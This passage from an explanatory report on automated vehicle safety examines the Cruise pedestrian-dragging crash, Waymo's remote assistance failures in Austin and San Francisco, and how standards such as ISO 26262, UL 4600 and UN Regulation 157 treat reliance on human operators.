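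This ranking makes sense when a sensor or computer fails. After a collision, however, a car may be able to drive normally despite having very little information about what is around or beneath it. The San Francisco car was mechanically able to pull over, but it had lost track of the person it had just hit.

Staying still can also cause problems. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed public records of automated vehicles whose stops blocked traffic, hindered emergency crews and made access difficult for passengers and pedestrians. San Francisco's emergency responders had made dozens of complaints about such stops by robotaxis before the Cruise crash. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to program its cars to pull over at once.

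But before a car moves out of the way, its software needs to establish that the path is clear. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends in a stop. The pull-over in San Francisco fell short of that standard because the software's analysis of the surroundings left out the woman under the car.

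### What the remote staff could see

Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre could not steer the cars and did not watch them continuously. Koopman (2024) explains in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that they intervened only when a car sent a request for help. This car sent one, but it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for an answer.

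Within seconds of the impact, the car sent the centre a three-second clip of the collision. By Koopman's timeline, the staff also had live but slightly delayed video and sound within five seconds, when the car was already moving. A Cruise employee who later interviewed them noted that one had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and that another had seen the car already pulling over. These accounts are second-hand, because one declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel and the other did not reply. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before the staff connected, in which case they had even less chance to intervene.

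Even with a button that stopped the car at once, an operator who connected five seconds after the impact would have been too late to halt the manoeuvre. With an attentive driver's reaction time of 1.5 s, the operator would have pressed the button 6.5 s after the impact, when the car was already stopping by itself. To prevent the dragging altogether, someone had to act within 1.83 s of the impact, so even an operator watching live would have had almost no time to judge what had happened. A faster connection could have shortened the dragging, but the staff would have had a real chance to prevent it only if the car had waited.

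The staff could still have called an ambulance. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did so, and a bystander made the emergency call about two minutes after the crash. When responders arrived, they used the voice link in the car to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

### Disclosure, recall and the end of the service

The dragging also tested whether people could review the decision afterwards. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it. In meetings that day, Cruise played or tried to play a full video for regulators but did not point out the dragging, and internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even though its leaders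 knew it had moved again.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. That finding deserves some caution because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Its report does include testimony from an employee who had heard that a colleague left the meeting with the California Department of Motor Vehicles saying "we dodged a bullet".

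That department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

In November, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the fault could arise when a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The company said a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the October crash.

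Cruise faced penalties in 2024 for incomplete disclosure. California's utilities commission approved a settlement of $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, before the driverless service had returned.

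### Should a car wait for a person?

The recall improved the software, but the software still decided whether the car should move after a collision. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly after a collision for remote staff to get involved, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. A stricter rule would keep the car still after any contact until a person approves movement.

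In San Francisco, the strict rule would have had little downside because the staff connected within about five seconds, the speed limit was 25 mph, and the car was already in the outer lane. The rule would have prevented the dragging unless someone had wrongly approved the move. That was possible, since Cruise first classed the crash as minor based on its remote staff's description, and the first clip they received did not show the pedestrian under the car. An operator would therefore need a clear view of the ground around the car, and should refuse permission to move if the view leaves any doubt.

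On a fast road, a stationary car is itself a hazard. Let q be the probability that someone is under or against the car, r the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the stopped car, and w the wait in minutes. If driving over a trapped person and being hit from behind are equally bad, and moving carries no other risk, the car should wait when

q > r × w.

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 1% a minute in a fast lane and that the remote staff answer in half a minute. That makes the threshold 0.5%. After hitting an unidentified object that might be a person, a car should almost certainly wait. But if it has only clipped another car's mirror, the chance that someone is underneath might be one in 10,000, and waiting would be 50 times as risky as moving. The strict rule is too broad for fast roads. A better rule would keep the car still after contact with anything that might be a person,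 but let it leave the lane after contact that clearly involved only vehicles.

This calculation leaves out the risks of moving. *Automated vehicles* (2026) says the hard shoulder is usually the safest place to stop, especially on a highway, but warns that a faulty car may swerve into a more dangerous lane on the way there. A car that sets off after a long pause can also confuse drivers who expect it to stay stopped.

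The length of the wait matters most. If the staff take ten minutes to answer, the threshold in the fast lane rises from 0.5% to 10%, and a rule that makes the car wait after every possible contact with a person may create more danger than it prevents. A remote centre that answers in seconds on a quiet evening may take much longer when many cars need help at once.

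## Waymo's remote assistants: a wrong answer in Austin and a backlog in San Francisco

Unlike Cruise's car, which moved off without waiting for its remote staff, cars run by Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, often do wait. This went wrong twice within a month. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a power cut led so many cars to send requests for help at once that some stood in traffic until somebody answered. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, who answered it wrongly, and the car drove past the bus.

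### From the car's question to the answer

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). The car initiates each request, because nobody in the assistance centres watches the fleet for trouble. Its software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed without help. The request goes to a free assistant, or "agent" in Waymo's terms, who is certified for that kind of question. The easiest tasks include checking whether the car is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path round an obstacle.

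Zoox, a rival company, told the senator that its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned next move. Waymo tests its agents for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which suggests that they too judge the scene largely from images.

The agent replies with a fact, such as "yes" or "no", or with a suggestion, then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any other car. The car controls its own driving throughout and keeps working on the question while it waits for a reply. Waymo says the car settles the vast majority of its requests before the agent answers.

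Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public version of the letter, describes the agents' answers as advice that the car can use or reject. In one of its examples, the car delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But the car can also reject good advice. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a passenger's video in which a Waymo representative, trying to free a car stuck sideways across a road, admits that it is "not taking my suggestion". The outlet could not verify Waymo's side of the story.

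Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at a fixed angle. The company says it has used the tool only in training.

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, revealed that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies that month, and his office published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table shows what five of the companies told him. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant.

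| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Can an assistant drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad), medians | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
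| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. About half the agents work in the United States, including a specialist team that handles collisions, the police and towing. The fleet later passed 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, so the ratio has probably changed.

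The signal delay is only a small part of the wait, because the request also has to reach an agent, who must look at the scene and reply. Waymo says the whole process takes "a matter of seconds" on average. It doesn't give a worst case, which matters more than the average for a car stopped in a junction.

Whether one agent can serve 43 cars depends on how often the cars send requests for help, and all seven companies refused to disclose that rate. Waymo also withheld the share of sessions in which a person's input changed what the car did, calling such figures trade secrets. It says only that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved.

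Waymo points instead to its training and checks. Agents must pass a test for each kind of request, take recertification training every six months, and lose their certificate at once if they make a mistake. Supervisors measure how accurately and how quickly agents answer. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that Waymo's practices matched the industry's own guidelines, though an audit of practices does not show how often the agents are wrong.

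### The answer in Austin

The school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both of its stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side that tell traffic to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the order of events:

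1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed, on the Waymo's side of the road.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

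Nobody was hurt. Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing traffic prompted the car to query the remote agent. That is plausible, but the NTSB gives only the sequence of events. It does not explain why the car sent the query, what the agent could see, how long the agent took to respond, or why the agent answered "No". The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

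Markey's office treats the case as evidence against all seven companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Neither is a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and the licensing gap that the senator's inquiry found concerned staff in the Philippines. A delay of 150 ms could hardly matter to a stationary car beside a bus with its stop arms out.

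The office's more important question is why the car followed the advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. Checking an answer about what its sensor data means is much harder, because the car requests that help only after failing to interpret the data itself. Waymo's safeguard therefore works best against advice that would cause an immediate collision, and the Austin answer was not that kind of advice.

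The car could still have treated the answer as evidence and not as a fact. Suppose it was 90% sure that the bus had active signals, and that agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should stay put unless the probability that the signals are active is below about 1%. A single "No" is not enough, even from an agent who is nearly always right. Even if the car had started with a 50% probability, the answer would still leave a 2% chance that the signals were active. A "No" from a second agent would bring the 16% down to about 0.4% if the two made their mistakes independently, though they might not if they were looking at the same poor image. Asking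 again would have taken only a few more seconds, and the car was already stopped where the law required it to remain.

Waymo's collision avoidance was still running as the car passed the bus, and would probably have braked for a child in view. The law makes drivers stop because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for braking to prevent a collision. On 23 January in Santa Monica, California, a girl ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit her. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo put the speed at impact below 6 mph and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. The estimate comes from the company's own model, but even if it is right, prompt braking did not prevent the collision, whereas staying still would have.

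The Santa Monica crash also shows a remote assistant doing the job well. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl had only minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an agent, also in Novi, called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. After the 2023 Cruise crash, nobody at the company is known to have made such a call.

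### Passing a bus without asking

Most of what investigators have published about Waymo and school buses concerns a software fault and does not mention a remote assistant. The first case to draw federal attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near pupils who were getting off, and continued down its other side.

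Waymo explained the fault when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a feature that keeps the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this fault. It had updated every car by 17 November, before the formal recall.

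The violations continued. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, Topka (2025) refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Blad reports 23 in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The recalled fault cannot have caused any Atlanta incident that happened before August. On 25 March a Waymo passed another Austin bus that had stopped for pupils, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

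On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

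The January case suggests one reason the recall may have fallen short. The update was meant to stop cars from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still for a bus, but that would not help a car whose remote assistant had told it there was no active school bus. Nobody has published how many of the other violations involved a remote assistant's answer, so it is unclear whether the wrong answer on 12 January was an isolated error or one of several.

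The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling, and Waymo refused. In a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), Peña said that Waymo's cars encountered thousands of school buses a week and that none of these incidents had involved a collision. He also said the cars did better around buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin.

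Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He counts two failed fixes and estimates, very roughly, that Waymo's rate of violations might be ten times that of human drivers. Because human drivers in Austin vastly outnumber robotaxis, a fair comparison needs the number of loading buses each group met, not just raw counts of violations. The East Oltorf Street incident supports Peña in one respect, since five human drivers passed the same bus.

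The district asked for a pause only in the mornings and afternoons of school days. Koopman lists other measures that would have kept the service running, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route them away from buses. A reader of Koopman's article objected that a few violations may be acceptable if the cars prevent many more deaths and injuries. Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million miles. If that is right, withdrawing the cars altogether could do more harm than good.

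### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came so close together that a backlog built up. Some cars then waited in streets already congested.

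City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, so some must have stalled more than once. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car manually.

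Robotaxis blocked fire engines and city buses. At a state utilities commission hearing, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo attributed the stalled cars to the backlog, but outside experts suspected other causes. Several told Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, that the power cut had probably disrupted mobile networks and cut the cars off from their assistants. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds two more possibilities. The cars may have rejected everything the assistants suggested, or Waymo may have sorted and assigned the requests badly, which would cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.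 He also noticed that some robotaxis could not move until an assistant had freed the robotaxis in front of them.

These causes could have worked together, since a poor connection makes each question take longer. Waymo says that a car which cannot keep a stable connection will find a safe place to pull over, yet many of these cars stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo's account still explains this better than a complete loss of contact does, because a car waiting for a remote assistant still has its connection and so might never start to pull over.

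Aurora, the truck company, says that if a remote assistant does not respond "for whatever reason", its truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Smith argues that what a car does while it waits for an answer affects how it should be classified. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, as no human driver would, he thinks it may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4, where Waymo places it.

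Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the jam an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He warned that thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake. Waymo said that the power outage had been significant, that it would make its technology adapt to traffic during such events, and that it had worked closely with the city throughout. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the company needed to be more proactive, and that he had phoned its chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles.

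### How a queue builds up

A modest excess of questions can produce a long wait, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 assistants each take 30 s to answer a question. Together they clear 80 a minute. If the cars send 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A new question then waits

600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes.

The assistants are working as fast as before, and demand is only 25% above what they can handle. At 80 questions a minute or fewer, there would be almost no lasting backlog.

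The queue is also slow to clear. If demand falls back to 50 questions a minute, the assistants can answer 30 more a minute than arrive, so they need another 20 minutes to catch up. Ten more assistants at the start would have prevented the backlog. Once it has reached 600, clearing it within ten minutes while questions still arrive at 100 a minute takes 80 assistants, twice the original number. This is a strong argument for acting early, whether by calling in staff or, as Koopman wanted, by taking cars off the road.

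The staffing in this example would look generous on an ordinary day. If 1,000 cars each send a question every 20 minutes on average, about 50 questions arrive in a typical minute. As long as the cars send them independently, that number varies by only about seven either way (the standard deviation is √50), and chance alone would push it above 80 in fewer than one minute in 10,000. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to send questions at the same time. If each sends them twice as often, demand rises to 100 a minute and stays there. Because this demand is correlated, the average of many quiet days is a poor guide to how many people an emergency will need.

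This calculation leaves out effects that could limit the backlog or make it grow faster. A waiting car may send no new requests, so with 1,000 cars in the city the queue could not grow forever. But stuck cars block others, which then need help too, and questions in a jam are harder to answer. If the average answer takes 40 s instead of 30 s, the assistants clear only 60 requests a minute and the backlog grows twice as fast.

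Waymo can share its agents between cities, which helps in a local emergency. But about a third of the fleet was in San Francisco, so a surge of requests there could also delay answers elsewhere.

### Would fewer questions be better?

Waymo decided to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote assistants. It had introduced these confirmation checks out of caution when the service was young, and after the outage it said it was adapting them to its current size. An update would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively".

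There is a good case for this. A check is worth having if the mistakes it prevents outweigh the mistakes it introduces and the harm done by waiting. Let e be the chance that the car's own choice is wrong, h the chance that the assistant corrects a wrong choice, and k the chance that the assistant overturns a right one. Let C be the cost of a wrong choice, D the cost of each minute's wait and W the wait in minutes. The car should ask when

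(e × h − (1 − e) × k) × C > D × W.

Suppose the car is wrong 1% of the time, assistants correct 90% of its mistakes and turn 0.1% of its right choices into wrong ones, and a mistake is as bad as standing in a junction for 1,000 minutes. Asking an assistant is then worth a wait of about eight minutes. An answer within seconds is very useful, but the 7.5-minute queue uses up nearly all the benefit. If better software cuts the car's error rate to 0.2%, asking is worth a wait of only 48 seconds. If assistants turn 1% of the car's right choices into wrong ones, asking does more harm than good even when the answer is instant.

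Waymo's cars may well now handle an ordinary junction with dark traffic lights better without human help. Outsiders cannot tell, because they would need to know how often a person's answer improves the car's decision, and Waymo withheld that figure, among others, from Markey. It cannot be worked out from the 7,000 crossings, because Waymo has not published how many of them followed a human check.

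The same reasoning does not justify fewer checks beside a loading school bus, where waiting does little harm and a mistake could kill a child. The recalled fault, which caused cars to pass buses, also shows that the software can be wrong with high confidence without any human input. A better rule would keep the car stopped until the bus's signals are clearly off, and let an assistant extend the stop but not end it alone.

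Acting decisively in a power cut also carries a risk. Police officers directed traffic at some of San Francisco's junctions during the outage, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive against an officer's signal. On 20 November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of trouble with manually controlled junctions and closed motorway lanes. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across a motorway to hold traffic back. A car should hesitate in such situations, though nothing published links these faults to the update that followed the outage.

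Even if the cars asked fewer questions, many could still need help at the same time. On 4 July 2026, fireworks and heavy traffic again disrupted Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, writes that the jams drained many cars' batteries, which made the jams worse. Extra assistants answering questions could not have recharged the cars.

Waymo could also reduce the load while keeping human judgement. Assistants could first answer the car that is holding up the most traffic, and a car that has waited a minute could pull over before it reaches the junction. Cars at the same place could also share an answer. If five robotaxis at a junction need to know whether an officer is directing traffic, an assistant could look once and answer all of them, which would cut the 100 questions a minute in the example to 20. However, an error like the one in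 Austin would then send five cars forward instead of one.

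## Road vehicle standards: how much they rely on the human

Uber counted on its operator to brake in an emergency, and Waymo counts on its remote assistants to answer quickly and correctly. Engineering standards and vehicle regulations are supposed to make manufacturers justify expectations like these, but they differ widely in what they let a manufacturer expect of a person.

| Standard | What it covers | What a manufacturer may expect of a person |
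|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | To keep control after a fault, if enough people could |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without any fault | Some control, but also foreseeable misuse |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles that drive without supervision | Nothing from a driver; other people's help only with evidence |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Level 3 and 4 systems | A takeover at Level 3, with evidence |
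| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 driving on motorways | A takeover within about ten seconds, or the car stops |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving in general | A takeover from inside the vehicle, for some features only |

The ISO and UL documents are voluntary, though a court may ask whether a manufacturer followed them. UN regulations bind the countries that apply them.

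### ISO 26262: credit for the driver

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles – Functional safety* (2018), deals with hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers give each hazard three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 means more than a tenth of driving time.
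- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how likely the driver, or someone else involved, is to avoid the harm.

Together the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result for hazards with no zero rating. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For totals below 7, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

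Suppose a fault could make a car swerve at speed. The harm could be fatal (S3) and the car spends much of its time at such speeds (E4), so the safety integrity level depends on how easily the driver could keep control.

| Controllability | Share of people able to avoid harm | Level | Target for dangerous random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Under 90% | D | Under 10 per billion hours |
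| C2 | 90% to 99% | C | Under 100 per billion hours |
| C1 | 99% or more | B | Under 100 per billion hours (recommended only) |

A hazard can be rated C3 even if most drivers, say 85%, can control it. Once a manufacturer can argue that 90% would control it, the hardware is allowed to fail ten times as often, and the rules for designing and testing the system become less strict.

That discount is reasonable if drivers perform as well as the rating assumes. A hundred failures per billion hours, of which drivers control 90%, lead to ten crashes, the same number as ten uncontrollable failures. But if only 72% of drivers cope, the share who avoided the object in the Volvo experiment, the hundred failures lead to 28 crashes. The comparison is loose because the Volvo drivers faced a limit of the system rather than an electronic fault, but it shows how much an optimistic rating can understate the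 number of crashes.

The evidence for a rating can be weak. Under the standard's guidance, a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope can support a C2 rating. If the true share were 85%, all 20 would cope about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the trial shows with roughly 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers can cope, but C2 requires 90%. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers without a failure, and showing 99% would take 299. According to the guidance, a trial large enough to prove C1 may not be feasible, so engineers have to rely on judgement for the rating that reduces the safety requirements most.

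When nobody is driving, a manufacturer can claim little of this credit. The reactions of people outside the car still count, such as a pedestrian jumping clear or a following driver braking, but a manufacturer can rarely show that nine in ten would avoid harm. The swerving fault is therefore rated C3 and D again, even if the electronics are the same as in a car with a driver.

A robotaxi also has to respond to faults differently from an ordinary car. In an ordinary car, a faulty assistance system can often switch itself off and warn the driver. In a robotaxi, that would leave a moving vehicle with nothing in control, so enough of the system has to keep working to stop the vehicle. ISO 26262 lets engineers meet a level D requirement with two sufficiently independent channels, each built to level B, with the second replacing the driver as the backup.

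Level 2 cars are an awkward case because the driver is present but only watching. The manufacturer's safety assessment can still count on that driver to control a fault. But supervising drivers tend to act later than people who are steering, so a trial with alert volunteers at the wheel would overstate how many owners could control the fault.

### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

The software's handling of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe would have violated little in ISO 26262, because no component broke. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was inadequate. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles – Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of harm.

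The standard distinguishes two weaknesses. The specification may be inadequate, or the system may perform too poorly to meet it, as when a classifier mistakes a person for a vehicle. Either weakness leads to dangerous behaviour only under certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They then try to reduce the number of hazardous situations by fixing the known ones and searching for the unknown ones.

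Applied to a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. The triggering condition is a person pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark, away from any crosswalk.
2. The specification is inadequate because it gives pedestrians no goal of crossing there. Performance is also poor, because the label keeps changing and each change erases the object's history.
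3. The dangerous behaviour is a failure to brake, and the harm could be fatal.
4. The team changes the design, for example by keeping the history when the label changes, or restricts where and how fast the car may drive.
5. The team tests the changed system on this situation and its variations, then drives and simulates widely to look for situations nobody thought of.

Uber did much of step 4 after the crash. It could have done so before, because it already knew about jaywalkers and was training its operators to look out for them.

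ISO 21448 gives the driver less automatic credit than ISO 26262 does. Under ISO 26262, a good controllability rating can lower a hazard's integrity level, but ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. The team can set a hazard aside at the start only if it causes no injury or people can generally control it. Otherwise the team has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has to examine driver behaviour when estimating that risk. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes a driver who trusts the system too much and stops watching. By 2018 Uber had caught operators using their phones, so an analysis of this kind could not have assumed that the operator would reliably brake.

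The method's weakness is unknown situations. Engineers can estimate how often testing still turns up new hazards, but they cannot list the hazards they have not found. Before October 2023, probably few lists included another car throwing a woman into a robotaxi's path and the robotaxi then trapping her underneath.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083: arguing that the vehicle is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones, and attaches tests, analyses or records to each.

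UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, lists topics that such a case must address and common mistakes in addressing them. Its principal author was Koopman, whose criticism of Cruise and Waymo appears above. The standard requires an independent assessment but does not prescribe a test or a maximum crash rate.

UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a manufacturer cannot fill a gap in its safety argument by relying on an attentive driver. Safety can still depend on other people. Mechanics have to clean the sensors, passengers may open a door in traffic, and remote staff may answer questions. If the argument depends on any of them doing something, the manufacturer needs evidence that they can and will do it.

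Waymo's blackout shows what that might involve. Suppose a company claims that a stopped car gets help before it becomes a danger. The claim depends on having enough assistants when many cars ask at once, on their answers being right, and on the car acting safely if no answer comes. Average response times on quiet days would not support any of these conditions. A rehearsed power cut would be better evidence that there are enough assistants. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. Here an indicator could be the share of requests still unanswered after a minute. If that share passed a set limit, the claim would have failed, and the company would have to respond even if nobody had been hurt.

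ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, and calls for the manufacturer to assemble a safety case. Because the guidance covers Level 3, the safety case may rely on a person in the driver's seat. The manufacturer then has to address whether that person knows which mode is active, notices the request to take over, and is fit to respond. It also has to design for a person who meets none of these conditions.

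### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international rule for a car that drives itself while the driver looks away. It covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h.

When the system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It can start sooner if the car or the system has a severe failure. The car must brake by itself if a collision is imminent, so the regulation does not rely on the driver to respond to sudden hazards.

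At its full speed of 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in the ten seconds before it may begin to stop. The regulation aims for braking of no more than 4 m/s² during the stopping manoeuvre. Stopping at that rate takes another nine seconds and 163 m. For an event the car can predict, such as a motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. At full speed, that means at least 524 m before the exit.

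The regulation also requires the driver to stay available to take over. The car issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and at most 15 seconds later it issues a transition demand.

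Under Regulation 157, a driver can override the system by steering or braking, but the steering input must exceed a threshold meant to exclude an accidental knock. The system may also weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This makes sense because the driver may have been reading a moment before. Under Regulation 152, by contrast, a mistaken press of the accelerator can cancel emergency braking.

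Drivers of assisted cars get no such period. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, describes newer UN rules for driver assistance. These let a car begin a manoeuvre such as overtaking without asking the driver, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, provided a camera finds that the driver is looking ahead. The driver remains legally responsible. ETSC's *Briefing* argues that at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings the driver has little or no chance to override unless a foot is already on the brake. Every driver who crashed in the Volvo experiment was looking at the object, which supports ETSC's concern about relying on gaze. Drivers who must watch the road may therefore get one second, compared with at least ten for those allowed to look away.

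### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

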